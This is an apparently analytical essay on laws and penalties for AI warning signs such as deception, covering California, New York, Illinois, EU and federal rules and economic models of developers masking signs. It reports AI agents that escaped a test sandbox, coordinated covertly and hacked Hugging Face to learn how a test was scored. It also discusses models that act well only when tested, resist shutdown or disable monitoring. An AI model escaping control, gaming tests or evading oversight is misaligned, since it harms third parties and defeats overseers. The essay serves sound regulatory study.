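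The exception for evaluations presumably spares companies from filing a report each time they test for deception and find it. It also keeps much of the best evidence out of the reporting system, because researchers can look for deception most systematically in such tests. The government may still learn about the results through summaries of risk assessments. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers will largely decide how much these summaries reveal about a worrying test.

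The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. Article 3 lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list deception. The Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the Act, is somewhat broader. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including one in which the model copies out its own weights.

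### What the fines are for

The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that is not law.

| Law | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Maximum fine | What the fine is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Breaching these duties intentionally or negligently, or failing to cooperate with the Commission |
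| California SB 53 | Computation above 10^26 operations; a critical safety incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Failing to report or publish, making misleading statements, breaking its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Breaching the Act's requirements |
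| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as California, plus failing to have the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A critical safety incident; an imminent catastrophic risk | Report the incident; obey an emergency order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Breaching the duties or the order |

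The maximum fines under New York's RAISE Act were originally ten times as high as they are now. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

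For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is about $600 million. California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. California and Illinois apply these fines only to large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million must report a critical safety incident, but neither state's Act sets a fine for failing to report it.

Some fines depend more directly on a warning sign than others. A large developer can be liable for breaking its own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises that the company will stop using a model internally if the model tries to evade monitoring. If the model does this and the company keeps using it, California could seek up to $1 million. The state would have to prove that the warning sign appeared, but the violation would be the company's decision to ignore it. Because the company writes the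 framework, it can leave out such a promise, or change the framework later and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against precise promises.

Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether the developer has complied, and developers may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The audit requirement and the duty to have a framework begin in 2028. The Illinois text sets no such delay for incident reports, which developers must make within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

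Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power may matter more than the EU's fines. If the Commission found clear signs of danger, it could use the power before the model had hurt anyone.

### The FRONTIER Act

American federal law has no equivalent yet, but a bill called the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would change that. Its name is short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 21 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes its purpose as setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

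Its list of critical safety incidents is broader than the states'. A summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk mentions stolen weights and loss of control, and most of the categories would apply even if no one was harmed. If a model escaped and its developer recaptured it before it did any damage, the escape would still be reportable.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the Foundation for American Innovation calls unique. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Wilful violations would be crimes, punishable by up to ten years in prison according to PolicyRisk.

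Congress would be acting on a danger before it had done any harm, and the Secretary's evidence of that danger would be mostly warning signs. But the fine would still be for disobeying an instruction to suspend the model, so a developer that complied would pay no fine, however alarming its model was.

In exchange for this system, states would lose the power to impose new obligations of the same kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of a channel for employees to report violations. The second objection is serious for a law about warning signs, because the developer's staff will usually see them first. California and Illinois both protect employees who report.

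### Would the laws have required a report about Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing internally how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without anyone telling them to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its test.

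In August 2026, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

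In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the state laws arguably did not require a report of this event, though it looks like the kind that incident reporting is for. Only California's law was in force at the time. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on 6 July (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), less than a week before the attack began. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out every category except deception, and they find each part of that category uncertain.

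It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which may be a form of deception, or they may just have been using every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had a message board, which isolated agents are not supposed to have. This strengthens the case that they subverted OpenAI's controls, but it does not show whether they concealed the board from anyone.

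SB 53's exception for evaluations probably did not apply. The law excludes deception only when the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI designed its test to see whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running and covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but the statute also covers deception.

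The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They add that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more harmful, so the agents' skill at hacking does little by itself to show a material increase in risk.

A regulator could argue that the incident ought to raise anyone's estimate of the risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped the developer's control, and the statute names both as routes to catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune that the incident was clear evidence that society does not know how to build such agents fully safely. But the statute does not define "materially increased", and a developer that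 would rather not report can easily read it narrowly. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a second analysis, also concludes that the incident probably fell below the states' reporting thresholds.

Even if SB 53 did require a report, the consequences would have been small. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to describe it briefly to the state and say when it happened, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use. If it didn't, it could have been fined up to $1 million. SB 53 has no fine for the break-in itself, unless OpenAI broke its own safety framework by letting it happen. The public might not learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

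The EU's Act would also have suited the case poorly. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. The Act also excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not meant to do any.

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws have the order wrong. The government often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows greater risk, until somebody has investigated it. Reports are supposed to supply that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it. Under their proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but so would unexpected events, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures. The requirement can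 be this broad because filing a report is a small burden. If each report came with a large fine, developers would have good reason to ask for a narrower definition.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but does not consider the work finished. The governor vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed SB 53 after Wiener softened it.

### Other disclosures and the official response

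The Anadolu Agency reported similar incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the report, and the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed nothing comparable. They may still have had such incidents. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose incidents look the most dangerous.

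Officials have mostly responded with investigations under general powers. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it was not a response to it.

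Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on the day of OpenAI's disclosure. In an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Erin Houchin argued for the bill by citing that week's escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

The American government has already gone further against particular models, without using an AI statute. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, considers export controls a de facto "kill switch" for advanced models and thinks they raise serious due process problems. FRONTIER would make the Secretary's emergency order the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk,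 and would give the developer a hearing.

A developer that cannot sell its best model may lose far more than $1 million. If officials withdraw a model because it looks dangerous, the developer bears that loss even if it was careful and the model harmed nobody. Withdrawal comes closer to a sign penalty than any fine in the four AI laws does, though it isn't one, because its purpose is to stop the danger and no fine, damages or conviction follows. The fines in those laws punish a developer for what it did or failed to do after the sign appeared. Under the state laws, a sign that hasn't injured anybody counts only if it is a fairly specific kind of deception.

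## When does a penalty make developers safer, and when does it make them hide the sign?

A penalty on a warning sign makes a developer safer when reducing the danger is the cheapest way to avoid the sign. If hiding the sign is cheaper, a developer that considers only its own costs will hide it, and its model will stay just as dangerous. Economists have studied how burglars and fraudulent companies make this choice. Computer scientists have studied how students and spammers make it, and can say fairly precisely which rules lead people to improve rather than cheat.

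### When a proxy crime is worth having

Bystranowski and Mungan set the benefits of a proxy crime against its costs. Some offenders give up their plans because the new offence makes them riskier or less profitable, and the police stop others before they do any harm. Against this, innocent people give up harmless activities, and the state has to pay for the punishments. Averaged over the population, the gain G and the loss L are:

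G = g × [H(0) − H(s)] + g × p × H(s)

L = (1 − g) × B(s) + C(s)

- s is the severity of the punishment for the proxy.
- g is the share of the population who are potential offenders.
- H(s) is the average harm a potential offender would do if nobody stopped them. H(0) is the same harm when the proxy goes unpunished.
- p is the extra share of harmful acts that the police prevent because the proxy is a crime.
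- B(s) is what an innocent person loses, on average, by giving up the conduct.
- C(s) is the cost of punishment. Each case has a fixed cost, which includes searches and hearings, and a further cost that rises with s.

The proxy crime is worth having if G exceeds L at some level of punishment. It can pass this test without deterring anyone. If the punishment is token, H(s) equals H(0) and innocent people carry on as before. The gain is then g × p × H(0), the harm that the police prevent because they have a reason to step in. This gain only has to exceed the fixed cost of the cases.

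Bystranowski and Mungan list six things that count against a proxy crime, and each has a counterpart in AI. One is a low p, meaning that catching the proxy is unlikely to prevent the harm. This should be less of a problem for warning signs in AI, because developers usually test a model before releasing it, when a regulator could still delay the release. But a fine alone would not prevent the harm, so the regulator would also need the power to act on what it learns.

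Expensive cases count against a proxy crime too, whether the expense is fixed or grows with the punishment. Police can find burglary tools during unrelated searches, and customs officers can look for undeclared cash with the scanners they already have. Examiners' logs could make AI cases equally cheap, unless the regulator has to prove that the model intended to deceive. As for severity, longer prison sentences cost the state a great deal, while a larger fine mostly moves money from the company to the government. (A fine that bankrupts a developer may also end its safety work.)

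A small share of potential offenders also weakens the case. No developer wants its model to lie to examiners, so the nearest equivalent to g is the share of developers whose models are dangerous. If only 1 in 100 developers has a dangerous model, nearly all the developers who react to the penalty had nothing to fix.

Innocent people may also react strongly to a penalty. A traveller carrying a lot of legal cash can comply with the reporting rule by spending a few minutes on a form. A developer loses nothing if its harmless model stops lying, but it may avoid the penalty in other ways, such as running fewer tests or holding back a useful product. *Regulating harmless activity to fight crime* (Baumann and Friehe, 2014) finds that such rules distort the choices of both offenders and law-abiding people, and are worthwhile if the effect on offenders matters more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety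 Investment* (2026), which models AI providers and the firms that buy access to their systems, concludes that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, and so might slow its adoption.

The sixth condition is that the harm hardly responds to the punishment. Bystranowski and Mungan concede that when the punishment is very severe, some offenders may drop the proxy and do the harm without it, which limits deterrence. For AI, this condition is the most likely of the six to fail, because a model that no longer lies to its examiners may be just as dangerous as before.

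### A developer that can fix the model or hide the lie

The following model uses invented numbers. A developer's new AI system has a 20 per cent chance of lying to its examiners, and the developer pays a penalty if it does. There are two things the developer can do beforehand:

- **Precaution** costs $5 million. The developer finds and weakens the unintended aim behind the lies, which halves both the danger and the chance of a lie.
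- **Masking** costs $1 million. The developer trains the system to be truthful in the kind of test that examiners run, which halves the chance of a lie and leaves the danger unchanged.

If the developer does both, the chance of a lie halves twice, to 5 per cent. The developer wants the lowest expected cost and ignores any harm to other people.

Suppose first that masking is impossible, and call the penalty P, in millions of dollars. A developer that does nothing expects to pay 0.20 × P. One that takes the precaution expects to pay 5 + 0.10 × P. The precaution therefore saves money when the penalty is above $50 million. At $60 million, the developer expects to pay $12 million if it does nothing and $11 million if it takes the precaution, so it makes its system safer.

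Suppose the developer can also mask the sign, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.10 × P. Masking costs less than doing nothing once the penalty exceeds $10 million. It costs less than the precaution at every penalty, because both leave a 10 per cent chance of a lie and masking is $4 million cheaper. For a developer that has already masked the sign, adding the precaution would cut the remaining chance of a lie from 10 to 5 per cent, saving 0.05 × P. That saving exceeds the precaution's $5 million cost only if the penalty is above $100 million.

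| What the developer does | Danger | Chance of a lie | Expected cost, $5m penalty | Expected cost, $60m penalty | Expected cost, $120m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full | 20% | **$1m** | $12m | $24m |
| Masking | Full | 10% | $1.5m | **$7m** | $13m |
| Precaution | Half | 10% | $5.5m | $11m | $17m |
| Both | Half | 5% | $6.25m | $9m | **$12m** |

A penalty between $10 million and $100 million is worse than none, because the developer spends $1 million on masking without making anyone safer, and the regulator sees half as many warnings. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also describes a model in which a weak rule does harm. A weak minimum safety level that applies only to firms adapting a general-purpose system can make their products less safe than having no minimum.

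A penalty of $120 million would work on this developer if it had that much to lose. A company with only $80 million cannot lose more than that, so it will mask the sign however large the official penalty is. The penalty needed also rises quickly as masking improves. If masking removed 90 per cent of the lies instead of half, the precaution would cut the remaining chance only from 2 to 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. If masking removed every lie, no penalty would be enough.

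The economist Gary Becker argued that the cheapest way to deter offences is to combine very large fines with a small chance of detection. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money on avoiding detection. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extended Malik's analysis and found that the highest fine is still best provided that offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to how often the authorities impose penalties than to how heavy the penalties are.

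### Penalising the masking as well

The regulator could penalise masking instead of raising the penalty for the lie. Suppose the penalty for a lie stays at $60 million, and m is the expected penalty for masking (the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator discovers it). Masking alone then costs $7 million plus m, masking with the precaution costs $9 million plus m, and the precaution alone still costs $11 million. Once m exceeds $4 million, the precaution alone is the developer's best choice.

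The $4 million is the difference in price between the precaution and masking. The penalty for lying doesn't affect the comparison, because both responses reduce the chance of a lie by the same amount. If the regulator discovers one case of masking in ten, the fine for masking has to be more than $40 million.

A developer can hide the masking too, which weakens this solution. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) observes that a heavier penalty for securities fraud deters some fraud but leads the remaining fraudsters to hide theirs more carefully. Similarly, a penalty for the cover-up deters some hiding but leads people to put more effort into concealing whatever they still hide. Sanchirico calls this a "mixed message".

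Suppose that in the model m is $5 million, and the developer can halve the chance of discovery by spending another $1 million to make the masking look like ordinary training. Masking now costs 7 + 1 + 2.5, or $10.5 million, which is less than the $11 million for the precaution. The regulator would have to raise m above $6 million to make the precaution cheaper again, and the developer could then look for another way to hide the masking. Sanchirico concludes that penalties are a fairly poor way to discourage concealment, and that designing investigations to make concealment difficult is often better.

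The law also cannot regulate some ways of avoiding a penalty. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of offenders who never create incriminating evidence, and shows that punishing other kinds of avoidance does not necessarily reduce total avoidance or deter more crime. An AI developer could do this by running fewer tests. Suppose this halved the chance of a recorded lie and lost the developer information worth $2 million. Its total expected cost would then be $8 million, so no fine for masking would persuade it to spend $11 million on the precaution.

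Tabbach and Nussim find in *Controlling Avoidance* that where governments can regulate avoidance in advance, for instance by taxing it, doing so reduces the incentive to engage in it. A government could tax radar detectors, which drivers use to avoid speeding fines. Taxing training that developers use to avoid penalties would be harder, because training a system to be honest and training it to be honest only in tests may look much the same from outside.

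### Stricter rules for people who cheat

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases, such as school applicants, by features the rule's designer can observe. Classification is strategic when the applicants know the rule and can change their features.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who heard about it could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant then changes his features if doing so will get him accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to him. Jury wants the verdict on the changed features to match the truth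 about the original ones.

A jury can often succeed by asking for more than it needs. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family. If the school requires 150 books, a family with 101 will buy 49 more, but a family with 100 would have to spend as much as the place is worth, so it won't bother. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted.

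Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly ideal rule when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change is a value attached to the new features minus a value attached to the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. Buying books fits this definition, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

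An AI regulator could copy the school. If it worries about systems that lie in more than 10 of 1,000 tests, it could set the limit at 2 and assume that developers will mask some of the lies. This works only if developers have to spend more to mask more lies. If $1 million of training can mask nearly all the lies of any system, dangerous systems will pass the stricter limit as easily as the old one.

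Even where the stricter limit works, it only identifies the dangerous systems. The family with 101 books had to buy 49 it did not want, and no child learned anything from them. The game treats every change Contestant makes as gaming, so it cannot show how a rule might lead developers to make safer systems.

### Which kinds of effort a rule can reward

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish useful effort from gaming. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the features that these activities improve, such as marks, and not the activities themselves. The evaluator must choose a "monotone" rule, under which better features never lead to a worse result and there is always at least one feature whose improvement leads to a better result.

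Whether such a rule can reward an activity depends on how much effort the person would need to replace it. Suppose some mix of the activities takes less than an hour and improves every feature at least as much as an hour of the desired activity does. Then under every monotone rule, the person's best choice includes none of the desired activity. If no such mix exists, there is a rule under which spending all the available effort on the desired activity is a best choice, and it can be as simple as a weighted sum of the features.

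Their example is a student who has a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying are the fastest ways to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that studying is the best use of the student's time. If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 48 minutes to match an hour of studying, and no weighting would work.

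In the penalty model above, a penalty above $100 million led the developer to take the precaution only because the developer could mask just once. Masking reduces the lies as much as the precaution does, but costs $1 million instead of $5 million. If each further $1 million of masking halved the remaining lies again, the developer would keep masking and never take the precaution.

As in the classroom, one remedy is to penalise several signs that share a cause. Suppose the regulator replaces the $60 million penalty for lying with a $10 million penalty for each of six signs, such as lying, resisting shutdown and switching off monitoring. Each sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, so a developer that does nothing still expects to pay $12 million. The precaution costs $5 million and halves the chance of every sign, which brings the total expected cost down to $11 million. A mask costs $1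 million, works on only one sign and saves $1 million in expected penalties, so masking all six leaves the total at $12 million. The developer now chooses the precaution.

This depends on there being no single way to hide all six signs. A system that recognised when examiners were testing it, and behaved well only then, would hide them all. The signs must also come from the same aim, or the precaution would not reduce them together.

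### Why the regulator has to know what causes what

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming and improvement causally. Let Y be the quality that a rule is meant to promote, such as an applicant's programming skill. The improvement that the rule produces is the average value of Y after people respond to it, minus the average value before. If this difference is greater than zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, even if everyone's scores go up.

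They imagine a company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source software, which volunteers write and share. The company will find that contributors are better programmers, whether because skilled people contribute more or because contributing makes people more skilled. Its rule encourages people to contribute, but this will make them better programmers only in the second case.

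Their main theorem is that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which way the causes run. The theorem assumes a method that, for any features and costs, either finds a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Researchers who know which variables are directly linked, but not which one in each pair is the cause, could use this method to find the direction of every link.

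To test a link between A and B, the researchers use the method to look for a rule that would improve B when people can change only A. If A causes B, and some change in A would raise B on average, such a rule exists. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the method reports failure. Running this test once for each link determines the direction of them all. Observation alone cannot in general determine the direction of causes, so a person who can reliably design good incentives must know something more about causes, whether or not they think of it that way.

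This means a regulator could have strong statistical evidence that lying AI systems are more dangerous, and still not know whether penalising lying would reduce the danger. It would learn more from an experiment in which researchers take copies of one system, train half of them not to lie, and see whether those copies do less damage when they run a simulated hospital or power company. Miller and colleagues point out that nothing fundamental prevents this kind of causal analysis.

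The regulator could also learn from developers' reactions. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who learns which features affect the outcome by observing what happens when people change them. If accidents became rarer after developers reduced lying by their systems, then probably either the lying was one cause of the accidents or the developers had removed an underlying cause of both. This could work for common accidents. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the regulator would have to rely on lesser incidents and hope that they have the same causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which reviews this research, notes that learning about causes always requires some assumptions about how causes and effects are connected.

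### When a sign with no causal role is good enough

A sign that causes part of the harm is more robust, because a developer that actually removes the sign also removes that part of the harm. Suppose 40 per cent of the danger from a system comes from faults that its lies conceal. A developer that halves the lies and does nothing else reduces the danger by 20 per cent. If the sign only shared a cause with the danger, reducing the sign alone would not reduce the danger.

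Some signs are so closely tied to the harm that an offender cannot drop the sign without giving up the harm. Bystranowski and Mungan make this point about officials who accept illegal gratuities, because nobody can take a bribe without accepting something. Hardt and colleagues found a similar case in spam that links to harmful software. A spammer who deletes the link to get past the filter defeats the purpose of the message. Some AI disasters might require a system to switch off its monitoring first, and a developer that made this impossible would prevent those disasters.

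But the rule must measure the sign where it does harm. A regulator usually sees a system in tests, where a lie hides nothing that matters to patients or customers. If the developer stops the system from lying only in tests, it avoids the penalty and the harmful lies continue. Penalising a sign that causes the harm therefore prevents masking only to the extent that the regulator can observe the system in real use or make its tests indistinguishable from real use.

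Penalising a sign with no causal role can still make developers safer if masking the sign costs more than reducing the danger. This would happen in the first version of the penalty model, with one sign and no penalty for masking, if masking cost $8 million instead of $1 million. At a penalty of $60 million, doing nothing would then cost the developer $12 million, the precaution $11 million, masking $14 million and both together $16 million, so it would take the precaution. At penalties above $160 million, it would take the precaution and also mask the sign.

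Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this. A person's quality depends on a feature x. A second feature, z, reflects quality but has no effect on it, and the rule rewards only z. Whether quality improves depends on how changing x affects the effort needed to change z. Under one set of assumptions that fits their example, raising z by 1.25 units takes 0.98 units of effort on its own, but only 0.63 in total if the person also raises x by 0.75. The person therefore raises both, and quality goes up by 0.75. An AI developer would be in this position if the easiest way to stop its system lying in tests were to make it more honest in general.

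If the interaction runs the other way, the person finds it easier to raise z while letting x fall, and average quality goes down. This could happen at a company with one small team of safety engineers. A penalty on lying in tests might lead the company to move them from working on the system's aims to polishing its test answers, which would make the system more dangerous than it would be without the penalty.

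Developers may also choose masking when it is expensive, if it works well enough. Suppose that masking costs $12 million and removes 90 per cent of the lies. At a penalty of $60 million, the precaution costs $11 million in total, including expected penalties, and masking costs $13.2 million, so the developer takes the precaution. At a penalty of $120 million, the precaution costs $17 million and masking costs $14.4 million, so the developer switches to masking. Doubling the penalty has therefore doubled the danger. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) show in *Deterrence and avoidance* that, for crime in general, heavier punishment does not necessarily deter offenders who can take steps to avoid it, and may even increase crime.

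To avoid this mistake, a regulator would need to know roughly how much masking and precaution cost, and how well each works. Developers know this better than anyone, and have little reason to disclose it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), which designs audits of AI harms assuming that developers will react to the audits, also requires a calibrated model of the developer's costs and budget for reducing harm. The regulator would need to revise its estimates regularly, because a large penalty gives developers a reason to invent cheaper ways of masking the sign.

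## Is it fair to punish a developer for a sign?

Penalising a warning sign could make developers safer overall but still be unfair to some of them. Critics say that proxy crimes punish people who did nothing wrong, let the state avoid proving the real offence, condemn offenders for the wrong thing and weaken the stigma of a conviction. These objections come from criminal law, where the penalty may be prison, so they may not apply when a regulator fines a company.

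### Developers who did nothing wrong

The most basic objection is a short argument:

1. The state may punish people only for wrongful conduct for which they are to blame.
2. A warning sign can appear even though the developer did nothing wrong.
3. A penalty triggered by the sign alone will therefore punish some developers unjustly.

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak defends the first premise by arguing that punishment deliberately imposes a hardship on people, and that it is hard to see what could justify this unless they deserve it. Michael Moore applies the premise to burglary tools, arguing that merely having them is not wrong, so the state may not punish it, even to prevent a burglary. Bystranowski and Mungan quote his remark that such early intervention "gives liberty a strong kick in the teeth right at the start".

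The second premise is true of the model that lied about repairing a program, if its developer was careful.

How often this happens depends on how reliable the sign is and how rare the danger is. Suppose that 100 developers each have one model and that 5 of the models are dangerous. The sign appears in 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If the regulator penalises every model that shows the sign, it will penalise 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average, so only about 30 per cent of the penalised models will be dangerous. Most are safe, even though the sign is eight times as common among dangerous models, because there are nineteen times as many safe models.

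| Change to the example | Dangerous models penalised | Safe models penalised | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| The sign appears in every dangerous model | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| The sign appears in only 2% of safe models | 4 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 20 of the 100 models are dangerous | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| The regulator requires two such signs, which occur independently | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
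| Half the developers of dangerous models mask the sign | 2 | 9.5 | 17% |

Defining the sign so that fewer safe models show it is much more useful than detecting more of the dangerous models, which hardly helps. The regulator could also penalise the sign only in models it already has another reason to worry about, such as an ability to break into computer systems, since more of those are likely to be dangerous. Requiring two signs works well in theory, although the regulator then misses 1.8 of the 5 dangerous models instead of 1. It works less well if one harmless habit, such as always claiming success, produces both signs.

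William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than one innocent person suffer. *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (Bystranowski, 2017) lists other proposed ratios, from Voltaire's one guilty person to one innocent to Maimonides's thousand to one. The penalty in the first row meets none of these ratios, because it catches 4 dangerous models and penalises 9.5 safe ones.

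Even 30 per cent overstates the share of penalised developers who did something wrong, because a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. If two of the four dangerous models came from careful developers, only 2 of the 13.5 penalised developers, or 15 per cent, did anything wrong.

Alexander and Ferzan make an exception for people who are badly placed to judge a risk. This may well cover developers, who often cannot tell why a model lied and have a commercial reason to prefer a harmless explanation. The exception would support a rule against releasing a model that has lied to its examiners. It gives less support to a fine for the lie itself, which the developer did not choose.

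A release rule would also apply to a developer that knew its model's lie was harmless. Bystranowski and Mungan report that the philosopher Antony Duff thinks skilled drivers who safely break a speed limit show "civic arrogance" by doing what their fellow citizens refrain from doing. A company that trusted its own judgment and released a lying model, while its competitors had to hold back their own models, would be open to the same criticism.

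### Avoiding proof of the real offence

Moore also argues that a proxy crime is either unnecessary or a way to evade the ordinary standard of proof. If the forbidden conduct makes it practically certain that the accused committed the real offence, prosecutors can use it as evidence of that offence and don't need a new one. If it leaves a reasonable doubt, the new offence lets them convict someone whom the ordinary standard would have protected. He thinks a state that wants a lower standard should change its rules of procedure openly. Husak asks what the point of proof beyond reasonable doubt would be if the state could criminalise almost anything.

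This argument needs some adjustment for AI. Building a dangerous model is usually not an offence, so a regulator that penalises a lie is not avoiding the need to prove one. But the danger is still the reason for the penalty, and the regulator never has to prove that the model is dangerous.

Whether this violates the presumption of innocence depends on what that principle covers. If it covers only trials, a court that is sure the model lied may convict the developer of whatever offence the legislature has attached to the lie. If it also covers lawmaking, legislators must be nearly certain that anyone who commits the offence deserves punishment. Bystranowski finds the second reading more consistent with retributivism, the view that people should receive only the punishment they deserve, because an undeserved punishment is no better when a legislature causes it than when a court does. If legislators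 had to be 95 per cent sure, the sign in the example could appear in no more than about one safe model in 450. That limit would make it nearly certain that a penalised model was dangerous, but its developer might still not be to blame.

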